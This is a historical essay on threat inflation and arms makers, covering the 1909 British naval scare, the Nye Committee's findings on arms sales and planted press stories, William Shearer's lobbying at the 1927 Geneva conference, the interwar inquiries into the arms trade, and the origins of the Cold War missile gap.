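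Whether this was threat inflation depends on how much the Admiralty should have known before then. In its favour, it checked the alarming reports about early orders. But it seems to have been much less careful in testing its assumption that German yards were so fast, although every forecast depended on it. The surviving papers do not fully explain why it believed this.

### The historians who doubt the Admiralty

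Seligmann disputed the long-standing view that the scare was flimsy or contrived, and he quotes several historians who held it. A. J. A. Morris wrote in *The Scaremongers* that the fears rested on "assumption and suspicion" and lacked irrefutable evidence. Paul Kennedy played down the intelligence, arguing that no acceleration took place, and described British knowledge of naval matters before the war as thin. Nicholas Lambert suggested more generally that the Admiralty worried less about Germany than people have supposed and exploited public fear "for political and budgetary advantage".

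Seligmann answers Morris and Kennedy well on the early contracts, since Tirpitz admitted them, but they have the stronger argument on completion dates. The claim that mattered most to Parliament was how many ships Germany would have in 1912, and the Admiralty based it on little more than an inference from the size of the factories.

Seligmann's evidence that the Admiralty sincerely believed its figures, contrary to Lambert's suggestion, varies in strength. Winsloe's letter is hard to dismiss, because he gave the alarming figures privately to a fellow officer who did not need persuading. An internal Admiralty print of 1913 is weaker evidence. It still stated as fact that Germany had allotted the two contracts in autumn 1908, but Tirpitz had confirmed this long before, so the statement does not show that anyone had believed the figures of 17 or 21 ships. Fisher changed his arguments so readily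 that Seligmann judges him by his conduct instead, especially his refusal to compromise in 1909 after years of accepting cuts.

The date of one of Fisher's letters supports Lambert. In it, Fisher is delighted that McKenna had accepted the need for a big programme in 1909, and Seligmann quotes it to show how far the intelligence had changed McKenna's mind. According to his notes, Fisher wrote it on 5 May 1908, more than two months before the first rumour of early German orders. The Admiralty already had worrying reports about German capacity, so McKenna may well have been sincere. But the navy wanted more ships before it had the evidence that later did most to justify them, and it could have believed in the danger while also finding it useful in arguing for them.

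### What the firms gained

Coventry's incentive is easy to prove, although the usual account gets its timing wrong. Three shipbuilders, John Brown, Cammell Laird and Fairfield, set up the firm in 1905 to break into a market that Armstrong and Vickers controlled. It was still equipping itself when Mulliner first wrote to the Admiralty. By his own account in *Home News*, he had sent engineers abroad to buy machines for the largest gun mountings, and they found that German makers already had orders at least ten times as large. Idle plant became a problem later, and in January 1909 the directors complained that the lack of orders from their own government had frustrated an Italian contract.

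Mulliner lost his job, and by early August 1909 a newspaper report, *Imperial Defence*, was calling him the firm's "late director". He claimed that the Admiralty had refused to give Coventry contracts until his colleagues asked him to resign, and that a contract followed within days, as The Spectator (1909) reported. McKenna called his charges absurd and said that Coventry had been on excellent terms with the Admiralty throughout, according to The Spectator (1910).

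The timing fits Mulliner's story, but either his departure or the larger battleship programme could explain why Coventry got an order. Hansard (1909) shows that the Admiralty had asked Coventry to tender for turrets by 26 July, the day the government confirmed the four extra battleships, which would need guns. McKenna told the Commons that the conditional order for mountings came on 20 August (Hansard, 1909). Mulliner's successor, Rear-Admiral Reginald Bacon, had been the navy's director of ordnance and was better placed to win more orders.

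Coventry's naval work in hand rose from £83,332 in November 1908 to £1,117,333 in January 1912. But the firm lost £390,900 from 1908 to 1911, nearly half of it in 1911, when its works were busy. Lloyd-Jones and Lewis blame inefficient production. Vickers's net profits trebled between 1908 and 1913, and Armstrong's doubled. Most of the profit from the larger navy thus went to firms other than Coventry, which had complained in public. Mulliner may still have had an incentive to raise the alarm, despite Coventry's losses.

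### Whether the warnings changed the decision

Mulliner's warnings before the summer of 1909 seem to have gone mostly to officials and ministers. His letters to *The Times* began in August, about a week after the Commons had approved the extra ships. It was McKenna and Balfour who alarmed the public in March. A correspondent of The Spectator (1909) wrote that month that, after such a speech from McKenna, nobody should be surprised that other speakers stressed the danger.

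There is no good evidence that Mulliner disbelieved what he said. He continued his campaign after leaving Coventry, when he had less to gain from new orders, although by then he also had a grievance against the Admiralty. He was right about Krupp's expansion. Arming All Sides quotes against him Churchill's later remark that "there were no secret German Dreadnoughts", but that remark is compatible with two early contracts for ships that Germany had already announced.

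It is also difficult to find a decision that would have gone differently without Mulliner, whose case a Royal Commission took up again in 1935. The Admiralty had better sources and had committed itself before he saw Asquith. There is a stronger case that Dawson mattered, because he saw a keel that Heath could not get near, but the Sea Lords had threatened to resign well before he walked out on the ice. He may have helped them convince reluctant ministers, though nobody can say how much.

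By the time McKenna confirmed the second four ships in July, the German acceleration had shrunk considerably. He could point to only one ship that Germany had laid down early (Hansard, *Shipbuilding Naval Policy*). He also relied on the eleven large ships Germany had begun in three years, against Britain's eight, and on new programmes of four dreadnoughts each in Italy and Austria. The following March, an MP asked him whether he still expected Germany to have 17 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912. McKenna replied that Germany had 13 built or building and had not yet ordered the other four, so he could not give a reliable estimate (Hansard, 1910).

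## How arms firms sold to rivals, planted scares and opposed arms limits

Much of the evidence about the arms makers of 1909 comes from other people's papers, especially the Admiralty's. The evidence from between the world wars is more direct, because a US Senate committee obtained American arms companies' letters to their salesmen and business partners and published many of them.

### The committee and its letters

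Resolution 206 of 1934 ordered an investigation of the manufacture and sale of arms. People soon called the committee that carried it out the Nye Committee, after its chairman, Gerald Nye, a Republican senator from North Dakota. It held 93 hearings over 18 months and questioned more than 200 witnesses, according to the United States Senate's history. It could compel companies to hand over their files. The Wanganui Chronicle's *Armament Firms* (1934) reported that when the hearings opened in September, huge tables piled with documents surrounded the members, and Nye told reporters that these were only samples. Testimony and documents eventually filled 39 volumes, according to the Boston Public Library's *Historic Congressional Committee Hearings and Reports*.

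These letters are unusually good evidence of conduct because a salesman writing to head office has to explain what will make the customer buy, whereas a witness before a hostile committee chooses his words carefully. The salesman also names the customer, the rival and the firm paying him.

This evidence still calls for some caution. Dorothy Detzer, a pacifist campaigner, had helped persuade Nye to start the inquiry, and he promised beforehand that it would show that preparing for war was a matter of private profit. The committee chose which letters to quote, and salesmen had reasons to exaggerate their cleverness to their employers. The U.S. Department of State's *Representations by certain foreign governments regarding Senate Committee Investigating Munitions Industry* shows that diplomats from Argentina, Peru and China, among other countries, approached Washington about the hearings. *Topics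 of the Day*, however, reports that the Buenos Aires newspaper *La Prensa* condemned Argentina's protest. Because the committee could compel evidence only from American companies, it saw European firms mostly through their letters to American partners and the reports of their competitors.

### One sale as the argument for the next

Stories about arms dealers who frightened one country with another's purchases were popular long before the hearings. In March 1934 Fortune's *Arms and the Men* reported that Basil Zaharoff, the star salesman of the British firm Vickers, had used a sale to his native Greece to frighten Turkey into buying two submarines. The historian Jonathan Grant, in *Between Depression and Disarmament*, warns that such exposés mostly lacked evidence from inside the firms. He thinks their general complaints may be right but their details were often wrong or missing. For example,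 Fortune reported that the French-controlled Czech arms maker Škoda had helped to finance Hitler, but Grant says nobody has substantiated this claim.

The Nye Committee (1936) found better evidence of the same sales technique in South America. Just after the First World War, Chile bought what the committee called a considerable battle fleet from Vickers. *Armaments Enquiry*, a newspaper report of the hearings, describes the purchase as only six submarines and a couple of other vessels, but says American naval experts partly blamed it for the arms race that followed. The purchase alarmed Brazil, Argentina and Peru. Vickers then took the lead in selling to Chile and Argentina, while Electric Boat, an American submarine builder, took the lead in Peru and Brazil.

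The two companies were partners as well as competitors. They had divided much of the world's submarine trade between them, and Electric Boat received 3 per cent of Vickers's profits from the use of its patents, according to the Wanganui Chronicle. Electric Boat could therefore earn money when Vickers built submarines to its designs, and might then sell submarines to a neighbour worried by the purchase.

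The American government withdrew an offer of navy destroyers to Peru because it feared the sale might encourage a war with Chile, but Electric Boat went on negotiating. Its president, a Mr Carse, wrote that the arms Peru could afford would not ensure victory, since the other side was much stronger, and "would tend more to bring conflict to a point", but the company sold them anyway. When Peru and Chile later settled their dispute over the border provinces of Tacna and Arica, Electric Boat's vice-president, L. Y. Spear, complained to Vickers about "the pernicious activities of our State Department", whose peacemaking had slowed Peru's orders.

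Carse's letter is rare evidence of what a seller privately believed. It shows that he expected the sale to make war more likely and pursued it anyway, but it doesn't show that he lied to Peru about Chile.

Other salesmen used one customer's purchases more openly to sell to the next. When Colombia and Peru clashed in 1932–33 over Leticia, a port on the Amazon, arms companies kept each government well informed of what the other proposed to buy. An agent for Colt, the American gun maker, reported that a Vickers agent who had just sold Peru a huge order boasted to the Peruvians that he would sell Chile twice as much, and more modern equipment. The Colt agent was a competitor, so the boast may be exaggerated. When machine guns were scarce, salesmen could press Bolivia to order quickly by threatening to let Paraguay have them.

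The clearest example comes from China, where a government at Canton was defying the recognised one at Nanking. Boeing's agent sold ten aircraft to Canton. He admitted to the company that Nanking was angry, but said its fear of falling behind outweighed its anger, and called the Canton sale "quite a stimulant to the sale up here". Boeing replied that the Canton deal would be worth completing if only for its effect on Nanking. Both the agent and Boeing wrote that they expected one sale to produce another, so the evidence does not depend on a rival's gossip or on guesses about motive.

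After Boeing sold the ten aircraft to Canton, it could truthfully tell Nanking about them, and Nanking could check. A supplier that sells to both sides can therefore give a believable warning without exaggerating the threat, because it has helped to create the danger it describes.

Richardson's equations give a rough idea of how much the practice could be worth. Suppose two countries each hold 20 units of arms and react to each other with k = 0.5, as in the earlier example. A salesman persuades one of them to want 10 more units whatever its neighbour does. Once both have finished reacting, the first country holds 13.3 more units and its neighbour 6.7 more. A firm that supplies both countries therefore sells 20 extra units, twice what its salesman talked the first country into, compared with 13.3 for a firm that supplies only the first.

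Salesmen used money as well as fear. The committee found that almost every American arms company it investigated had at times resorted to what amounted to bribery. The Greymouth Evening Star's *Munition Trade Secrets* (1934) reported Spear's testimony that in South America "you had to grease the ways", although his company insisted that its commissions were not bribes. An official who ordered submarines because somebody had paid him may have used the neighbour's fleet only as an excuse.

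Bribery in one country could also create fear in its neighbours. Evidence about Colt indicated that the country widely blamed for starting the South American race in land weapons was the one whose officials were most open to bribes. Even if bribes had led to the purchases, the weapons would have given neighbouring countries a real reason to worry. American naval missions to Brazil and Peru also gave the arms companies considerable help. The missions led war games against "a potential enemy", which neighbouring countries could easily misread as American support for an attack.

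### News stories with a hidden sponsor

A salesman in a minister's office can hardly conceal whom he works for, but the sponsor of a newspaper story can stay hidden.

In April 1913, the Socialist deputy Karl Liebknecht told the Reichstag that German arms makers were using the French press to promote German rearmament. His best evidence was a 1907 letter from Deutsche Waffen- und Munitionsfabriken, a Berlin maker of rifles and ammunition. The Spectator reported at the time that the firm gave instructions for getting a widely read French newspaper to announce that France would double its order of machine guns. Liebknecht said correspondents would telegraph the news to Berlin, and the alarmed army might then order more guns.

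The letter is good evidence that the firm tried to plant a false story. It does not show that the attempt succeeded, although some newspapers later reported that it had. The letter was six years old, so it could not explain the anti-German feeling in France in 1913, which *Manufacturing a War Scare* connected with Liebknecht's charges. Another report, *German Defence*, extends the accusation about the French press to Krupp, but this letter came from a different company. Liebknecht's documents about Krupp concerned the bribing of War Office officials for information about contracts. The war minister called Liebknecht's statements a grave exaggeration and asked deputies to reserve judgement.

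The Nye Committee described a similar scheme in the United States before the Washington Conference of 1921–22, where the naval powers limited battleships and also discussed poison gas. American chemical companies had acquired German patents for a small sum. They wanted high tariffs to protect their new industry and justified them on grounds of national defence. Meanwhile, news stories from London and Paris gave Americans the impression that Britain and France were building large poison-gas factories to match Germany's. An agent of du Pont, the chemicals and explosives company, wrote some of these stories under an assumed name.

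In this case the companies wanted a tariff, so they could profit without selling any gas. The false name is strong evidence of concealment, but the committee did not establish whether the factories existed, and it admitted that its record of the companies' activities around the conference was incomplete. The stories' effect is also doubtful. The conference did little about gas beyond repeating older declarations, but an American advisory committee had recommended abolishing chemical weapons altogether, so the stories had not persuaded everyone.

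In a third case, the president of Bath Iron Works, a shipyard in Maine, asked the publisher of a string of newspapers to reprint a New York Herald Tribune story about the danger of war with Japan. Congress was considering a $617 million naval bill at the time. The Herald Tribune had already discredited the story's Chinese source in an editorial. The publisher ran the story prominently, and the shipbuilder thanked him for it.

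A letter to a publisher costs almost nothing, so even a small chance at a small share of new orders could make one worthwhile. The president was at least careless about a claim that suited him, and if he had read the Herald Tribune's editorial, he was knowingly spreading a bad story. The committee's summary does not record whether he had read it.

Companies also kept quiet about real dangers when silence was more profitable. In 1924 German firms began making and exporting military powder in violation of the Treaty of Versailles. Du Pont and the British company Nobel both knew, but neither told the State Department. Du Pont officials later explained that the violation was allowed because British and German chemical companies had close commercial relations. Du Pont's agent had written alarming stories about gas factories in friendly countries, yet the company kept quiet about a former enemy's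 treaty violation. Different people at du Pont may have made the two decisions, but both suited the business at the time.

### Wearing out the diplomats

The Nye Committee found no record of any munitions company helping a proposal to limit arms, and found that some had opposed almost every such proposal. These companies often preferred to delay proposals rather than argue against them openly. In 1924, when governments were discussing how to control the arms trade, Colt's licensee in Belgium suggested "lengthening the controversies" to wear out the bodies dealing with the question.

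The following year a conference at Geneva drew up a treaty on the traffic in arms. American manufacturers knew the names of their country's military delegates several weeks before the public did, and their objections received careful attention at a Department of Commerce meeting. According to State Department papers, the American delegation weakened the draft in two important respects. Du Pont's representatives concluded that the final version would cause "some few inconveniences" but would not seriously hamper exports. The Greymouth Evening Star reports that Electric Boat's Peruvian salesman tried and failed to become a delegate to a 1925 disarmament conference.

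Arms companies did not always have to lead the opposition to arms limits. When President Hoover supported an arms embargo in 1932–33, the Senate at first adopted the proposal without opposition. Senator Hiram Bingham of Connecticut then had it reconsidered and blocked it, and the munitions companies thanked him. The War Department had also opposed the embargo, because it wanted private factories to stay busy in peacetime so that they would be available in a war, even if that meant letting them sell modern weapons abroad. Bingham's action is therefore not enough to show that the companies had bought his support.

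### William Shearer at Geneva

William Shearer arrived in Washington in 1924 as a self-described naval expert and the inventor of a one-man torpedo. He entertained generously, warned congressmen against British imperialism, and publicised an exercise at the Naval War College in which the British fleet destroyed the American one in 80 minutes. Time's *Army & Navy* called him the most powerful big-navy lobbyist there and said that nobody knew whom he represented.

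In the summer of 1927, Britain, the United States and Japan met at Geneva to extend the Washington limits on battleships to cruisers and smaller ships. Shearer spent six weeks there, handing reporters a daily sheet of figures on the rival fleets. The conference ended on 4 August without an agreement. Two years later he sued the shipbuilders Bethlehem, Newport News and American Brown Boveri, the parent of New York Shipbuilding. He said they had paid him $51,230 for his work from 1926 to 1929 and still owed him $257,655.

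In his *Statement on Disclosures of Propagandizing Against Naval Reduction*, President Hoover (1929) demanded an explanation from the companies. The Senate held its own inquiry from 20 September 1929 to 11 January 1930 (Senate Naval Affairs Committee, *Alleged activities at Geneva Conference*, 1930, title page).

The yards had an obvious incentive to want the Geneva conference to fail. According to the Nye Committee, they held $53,744,000 in navy cruiser orders, which a successful conference would have cut materially. Bethlehem said the agreed fee for Geneva was $25,000, of which it paid a third. If the yards expected a 10 per cent profit, and a treaty would have cancelled half the orders, they stood to lose about $2.7 million in profit. Shearer's fee would then have been worth paying if he raised the chance of failure by just one percentage point. Three firms could also split the fee fairly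 easily, which fits Olson's argument about small groups.

The calculation leaves out the risk of exposure, which turned out to be considerable. According to *Big Navy Propaganda*, Charles Schwab, Bethlehem's chairman, had to tell senators that hiring Shearer was "most unwise". Frederick Palen, the Newport News executive who had hired Shearer, resigned.

### "An observer only"

The companies admitted hiring Shearer but denied hiring him as a propagandist. Clinton Bardo, the president of New York Shipbuilding, said that the industry's future was so uncertain in 1927 that his company needed to know how the negotiations were going, and had sent Shearer "as an observer only". He said that if Shearer did anything else, the company did not know about it. Bethlehem's president, Eugene Grace, wrote that he and Schwab had never heard of Shearer before December 1927, and that they ended his employment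 after learning what he did. Time reported that Senator William Borah asked whether the shipbuilders were "living in an intellectual cave".

Grace's account of his own ignorance may be true, but it is much harder to believe that the executives who chose Shearer wanted only an observer. Grace wrote that he soon discovered Shearer had been an active propagandist for years, and those executives could have discovered it just as easily. They had also already paid Shearer, in December 1926, to help a campaign for the American merchant marine.

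The Nye Committee found that shipbuilders kept paying Shearer into 1929, well after the 1927 conference. *American Shipbuilders* reports that in March 1929, shortly after Congress approved 15 new cruisers, he wrote to Homer Ferguson, the president of Newport News, claiming that a secret British document he had obtained had influenced the bill. He would have had little reason to report a legislative success to Ferguson if he had been hired only to watch the conference. Shearer also said in his lawsuit that the yards had hired him to write articles and make speeches, but this is weaker evidence because he stood to earn more if the court believed that his duties had been broad.

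Shearer probably believed in the cause. He was campaigning for a larger navy at least two years before the yards are known to have hired him, and he had already gone to court to stop the navy from sinking an unfinished battleship, the *Washington*, under the 1922 treaty. The newspaper owner William Randolph Hearst had paid for that case. The shipbuilders may have needed only to find a believer and pay his expenses. But Shearer lied about who was paying him, writing from Geneva to Linley Gordon, of a religious peace organisation, that he did not represent any company.

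Shearer's figures seem to have been accurate. Hugh Gibson, who led the American delegation, later said that the information Shearer handed out was correct, and British reporters who consulted his tables had to agree. His account of British intentions was less reliable, according to Viscount Bridgeman, who had been the minister in charge of the Royal Navy. In a letter to *The Times*, quoted in *Against Britain*, Bridgeman accused him of deliberately misrepresenting a statement that Britain would not dispute the American claim to an equal fleet. Accurate ship tables could easily have made a false story about British aims more convincing.

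### Why the conference failed

Shearer took credit for the failure of the conference when it suited him. Under oath he did not, and he also testified that none of the American delegates had wanted it to fail, according to *Naval Propagandist*. He had reason to exaggerate his influence to clients and to play it down before angry senators.

The governments had a serious disagreement that did not depend on him. The Spectator (1927) explained in August that the Americans insisted on limiting total tonnage, while Britain wanted many small cruisers to patrol its empire. Under an equal limit, Britain's patrol ships would have left it less tonnage for large cruisers. Suppose each country could have 400,000 tons of cruisers, and Britain needed 50 patrol ships of 5,000 tons each. Britain would have 150,000 tons left, enough for 15 large cruisers of 10,000 tons, while the United States could build 40.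 This was essentially the British Cabinet's objection. In December, however, The Spectator argued that the Cabinet had been wrong to let the conference fail over it, because nobody regarded the United States as a possible enemy.

Later historians also emphasise this dispute. *The Road to the 1930 London Naval Conference* says the immediate cause of failure was that the Americans could not win British concessions on cruisers. It adds that the governments later decided to confine naval specialists to an advisory role because the specialists had been unable to reach agreement.

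That detail leaves room for Shearer to have had some influence. The Poverty Bay Herald's *U.S. Naval Scandal* (1929) reports that Drew Pearson, who had covered the conference in Geneva, told the Senate that Shearer was often with the naval experts and seemed to be a real influence against Anglo-American goodwill. Wythe Williams of the *New York Times* thought that if the yards had hired Shearer to help wreck the conference, people at Geneva would say he had earned his money. But Williams added that Shearer was on good terms with every American delegate except the two most senior, Gibson and Admiral Hilary Jones. Jones said he had never spoken to Shearer.

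Shearer may have made the atmosphere worse and a compromise harder to defend at home. But it is hard to name a concession that either government would have made without him, and the argument over tonnage was enough to defeat the conference. He may have mattered more in Washington, where he used the same material during the debate on the 15-cruiser bill. Time reported that few congressmen realised they were getting second-hand arguments. But the evidence that he changed the vote is again mostly his own letter to a client.

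Shearer, whom many people blamed for wrecking a naval treaty, was a fairly small expense for the shipbuilders. *Big Navies* reports that Bardo testified that the three companies had paid Shearer about $46,750 in all, while American shipbuilders had spent $143,000, about three times as much, to promote the Merchant Marine Act of 1928, which concerned civilian shipping.

The public learned who had employed Shearer only because he quarrelled with the companies over money. Hoover said that every American had the right to campaign openly for a larger navy, but that he objected to companies with a financial interest doing so in secret. Richard Washburn Child, a former ambassador to Italy, agreed that the Senate should investigate the shipbuilders, but urged it to also investigate peace groups that hid who funded them.

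## How much the arms firms contributed to arms races

The letters described above show what arms firms tried to do, but they seldom show whether a government would have decided differently without the firms' efforts. Between the wars, three official inquiries examined the accusation against the firms. None found that the firms had caused the arms races of their time, but all three were in a poor position to determine whether they had.

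### The verdicts of the three inquiries

The League of Nations commission of 1921 collected complaints about private arms manufacture. According to Grant, these included charges that arms firms caused wars, used political influence to win orders, formed rings to exploit their own governments and bribed foreign officials. The commission also listed considerations on the other side. It said it could neither recommend abolishing private manufacture nor advise how to control it, as Sir John Simon told the Commons (Hansard, 1934). *The Secret International*, a pamphlet, misled people by presenting six of the complaints as the commission's conclusions and leaving out the opposing considerations and the commission's refusal to decide.

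Simon's correction doesn't clear the firms, because a commission that merely lists complaints has not tested them.

The Nye Committee tested the charges against American arms firms. It concluded in 1936 that some firms had occasionally had opportunities to intensify people's fears of their neighbours, and had used those opportunities for profit. On the gravest charge, that the firms had caused wars, it said only that its evidence did not show that wars had started "solely because of the activities of munitions makers". The committee pointed out that hardly any war has a single cause, so this finding is compatible with almost any influence short of total responsibility.

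The committee went further on arms races, saying that an unusually large sale to one country produced fear, hostility and bigger orders in the countries around it. Its South American evidence supports this but shows much less about why the first country wanted the weapons. A salesman for Federal Laboratories, one of the companies it investigated, described his sales as following trouble that had already begun, writing that "the unsettled condition in South America has been a great thing for me".

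The Senate cut off the committee's money early in 1936, after Nye suggested that the late President Woodrow Wilson had withheld essential information from Congress before it declared war in 1917. The U.S. Senate's *Merchants of Death*, a short official history, says the members found little hard evidence of an active conspiracy among arms makers. That finding does little to clear the firms, because they didn't need to conspire to exploit the same fear. Several of the firms selling to Colombia and Peru were competitors.

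The committee also admitted that the arms makers' activities in Europe had mattered more to peace than anything they did in South America or China. It left the investigation of those European activities to European commissions "with full powers", but the British commission, which had started work in February 1935, lacked such powers.

Sir John Bankes's Royal Commission could not put witnesses on oath or compel them to appear, so it relied heavily on scandals the Americans had uncovered. Arming All Sides describes the commission's 22 public sessions. David Lloyd George, who had run the Ministry of Munitions during the war, said that rearmament doubled the value of an arms company and disarmament halved it. The heads of Vickers replied that they made most of their profit in peacetime and that the government, their main customer, controlled them well. Sir Harry McGowan of Imperial Chemical Industries,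 which had sold chemicals to both China and Japan while they were fighting, said he had no objection to supplying both sides.

The best defence any of the firms offered came from John Ball of the Soley Armament Company, which sold surplus British weapons. He said that he did not cause wars but intelligently anticipated them. But the Nye Committee had already published a letter in which Ball said that selling a big block of his stocks could alter the balance of power among smaller states.

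Accounts differ on what the commissioners concluded about the firms. Arming All Sides says that the firms' own evidence persuaded them that war scares and other abuses were inherent in the industry. It quotes one commissioner, Spender, who took "a much lighter view" of the scandals until he heard the defence. But that was one member's recollection, and The Spectator's *The State and the Arms Industry* (1936), published the same week as the report, said that apart from one bad case of attempted bribery, nobody had proved that British firms behaved as badly as some foreign ones. The commission's unanimous report rejected nationalisation but asked for strict state control. The commission, which also re-examined Mulliner's warnings, seems to have thought the industry too dangerous to leave alone, without blaming it for any particular arms race.

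The Spectator rejected nationalisation on the grounds that a country at war needs far more factories and skilled workers than it can employ in peace, and foreign orders helped to keep them available. Governments therefore had their own motive for letting firms sell abroad. The Nye Committee quoted an American general who thought it "vastly more important" to keep du Pont making military propellants than to protect the secrets of how it made them. The committee complained that the United States was giving away its military advantages to keep its suppliers in business. If those exports fed arms races, the War Department was partly responsible.

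Sir Maurice Hankey, the Cabinet Secretary, testified to the British inquiry in favour of private firms, and the Cabinet then asked him what to do with the commission's report. In its reply, summarised in British Official Wireless' *Partial Acceptance* (May 1937), the government agreed that there should be no state monopoly and rejected most of the proposed controls. The Spectator's *The Trade in Arms* (1937) remarked that ministers enthusiastically endorsed every negative conclusion and could always find good reasons to reject a positive one.

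By then German troops were in the Rhineland and Britain was rearming, so the government needed the firms. The historian David Anderson, whom Grant quotes, writes that the controversy "ended unresolved under the treads of a rearmament campaign". Anderson's *The Ghost of Sir Richard Scott's Inquiry* adds that the commission had scolded the government for its lax control of arms sales abroad.

### What historians think drove the orders

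Most of the historians who have studied the firms think that customers, not salesmen, drove the trade. Clive Trebilcock complained in 1970 that interwar critics were "obsessed with the 'arms traffic'" and neglected the industry behind it. He thought bribery depended more on the country where a firm was selling than on the product being weapons. Grant reached a similar view of the years before 1914 in an earlier book. A review of that book, *Rulers Guns and Money Global Arms Trade* (2012), quotes him as putting "domestic agency over foreign manipulation" when explaining why arms imports grew.

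The dates of arms orders mostly support the view that the firms could not start arms races at will. Lloyd-Jones and Lewis find that British arms orders between 1899 and 1914 were concentrated in two periods, the South African War and the years from 1909. In the lean years after the South African War, private manufacturers complained that the state was exploiting its position as the only buyer. The interwar years were lean too. The Spectator noted in 1936 that British arms firms had given their shareholders "singularly little satisfaction" for a dozen years, although aircraft shares had recently boomed. If the firms could have started an arms race whenever they needed one, they would surely have done so in the 1920s.

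That is a strong argument against the idea that arms makers controlled governments, but a weaker one against the claim that they made existing rivalries worse. A firm that cannot start a rivalry may still be able to sell more weapons to the rivals.

Grant shows that small states in Africa, Asia and Eastern Europe usually had domestic reasons for buying from one company rather than another. That doesn't settle whether the firms increased total arms purchases, because a government could choose Krupp over Vickers for its own reasons and still buy more guns than it would have without either firm's salesmen. The reviewer thought readers would have to wait for an answer to Nye's question about the merchants of death.

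A letter that Sir Basil Zaharoff of Vickers wrote in October 1918, which Grant quotes, supports both sides. Zaharoff predicted that the new states of Eastern Europe would arm before doing anything else, and that nothing could stop them, so he didn't think Vickers had to create the demand. But a poor country that wants weapons can't order them until somebody lends it the money, and Zaharoff wanted Vickers to arrive with bankers and offer each state its first public loan, "out of which we will of course be paid" for the weapons.

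Credit is probably the best evidence that suppliers enlarged arms races. The Nye Committee found that some South American governments bought more weapons than they could normally pay for, and that this was one cause of their later defaults. American investors who had bought those governments' bonds had in effect paid for the arms. Without the loans, the governments might have feared each other just as much, but they could not have bought as many weapons.

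The firms also influenced arms races through new technology. Marchisio's *Battleships and dividends* describes private companies as the driving force behind technical innovation in armaments by 1914. An improved weapon can make a neighbour's existing stock look inadequate even if nobody's intentions have changed. The Nye Committee said that travelling salesmen constantly told customers they had something deadlier than ever before, and that the potential enemy was buying it or would be. But governments also wanted better weapons and would have paid somebody to develop them.

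In its most ambitious argument, the committee traced a chain of events from the failure to stop German rearmament in the 1920s to French orders for border fortifications, a British and French race in aircraft, and the collapse of the disarmament conference that opened in 1932. Du Pont had kept quiet about the rearmament. The committee's account shows who made money at each step, but not that anyone would have enforced the treaty if du Pont had reported the rearmament to the State Department in 1924.

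On this evidence, governments mostly decided whether to arm, and suppliers had more influence over how many weapons they bought, how soon, and how advanced the weapons were. That influence could still have had a large effect where two neighbours reacted strongly to each other.

### The missile gap, 1957–61

The Cold War is a better test, because the American government has declassified the estimates that officials were arguing about. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans came to believe the Soviet Union was building ICBMs much faster than the United States, and called the supposed Soviet lead the missile gap.

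The following figures are forecasts and estimates of Soviet ICBM strength in 1961. They come from the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), Bird and Bird's official study *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, and the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961). Some count missiles and others count launchers.

| Who estimated, and when | Soviet ICBMs in 1961 |
|---|---|
| All agencies jointly, December 1957 (possible) | 500 by mid-1960 to mid-1961 |
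| All agencies jointly, February 1960 (probable) | 140–200 |
| Air Force, 1960 | about 200 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | about 50 |
| All agencies except the Air Force, September 1961 | 10–25 |
| Air Force, September 1961 | about 50 |

Even the estimate of 10 to 25 was somewhat high, according to the CIA's review. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* says that the Soviet Union had deployed only two ICBMs by the end of 1960, and that the United States never had fewer ICBMs than the Soviets.

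### Where the numbers came from

The forecast of 500 missiles began as a forecast of bombers. The journalist Fred Kaplan tells the story in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint. In July 1955 American attachés counted 28 long-range bombers flying over a Moscow air show, and Air Force analysts inferred that the Soviet Union had about twice as many. They also calculated that it would need roughly 500 to destroy the American targets they assumed it wanted to hit. To make their forecast, they combined this figure with the floor space of the Moscow factory and the learning curve, a rule American aircraft companies used for how production speeds up with experience.

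Economists at the CIA noticed that the numbers on the bombers' tails ended in 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, but never in 25 to 29. The factory was therefore making bombers in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed, so the forecast was far too high. By the time the agencies accepted this, Sputnik had gone up. Kaplan writes that Air Force intelligence essentially changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the figure.

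This was the kind of circular reasoning Kaufmann describes, since analysts inferred Soviet weapons from Soviet aims. They could reason this way because they knew so little about Soviet missile production. Sherman Kent, the head of the CIA's estimates board, drafted a note in February 1961 admitting that the evidence on production was so fragmentary that he would have preferred to give no numbers. He felt he had to give them because the ICBM was the one threat to which the United States had no answer.

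Soviet leaders deliberately made the problem worse by exaggerating their strength, which can help a rival's arms makers more than lobbying can. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and later told his son that what mattered was that Americans believed in Soviet power. CIA analysts accepted his claim of mass production as fact in 1959.

The agencies shared their evidence, so differences in secret information cannot explain why their forecasts for 1961 were so far apart. The Air Force, which would receive most of the money for new bombers and missiles, gave the highest figure, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for the same budget, gave the lowest. The Army and Navy figure was twice the upper estimate of September 1961, and the Air Force figure was eight times that estimate. Ignorance seems to explain the error they shared, and institutional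 interest seems to explain much of the difference between them. The officers may still have believed their figures. Kaplan describes Air Force analysts as under constant pressure over their estimates, which could bias a forecast without anyone lying.

### The contractor in the story

Thomas Lanphier was an executive at Convair, which built the Atlas, the first American ICBM. He had been an assistant to Stuart Symington, a former Secretary of the Air Force who was now a Democratic senator hoping to become president. In August 1958 the two men told CIA director Allen Dulles that his agency was badly underestimating Soviet missile tests.

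The CIA had detected six ICBM tests. *Letter From Senator Symington to Eisenhower*, written that month, cited two estimates of Soviet long-range firings since the start of 1957, one of about 80 and the other of about 55. Symington also pointed out that the United States expected to fire about 100 test missiles by the time it had some 64 Atlases ready for use, and he questioned how the Soviet Union could go from six tests to 500 working missiles in two or three years.

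Symington and Lanphier were right that the CIA's count of Soviet missile tests did not fit its forecast of 500 missiles. They concluded that the CIA had missed dozens of tests. Over the following months the agency looked for those tests, did not find them, and gradually accepted that the forecast was wrong instead. Lanphier's company knew more than almost anyone about how long an ICBM took to develop. That knowledge let him spot a real error, but he resolved it in the direction that would sell more missiles.

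Lanphier's claims seem to have started inside the government. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*, the president understood that they came from working-level intelligence officers, who heard parts of unreliable reports and never saw the final assessment. Kaplan says that Air Force officers feared the CIA's low count of tests would endanger their missile programme. Lanphier was passing the officers' case to a senator, much as Mulliner's successors in the 1930s passed newspaper stories to publishers.

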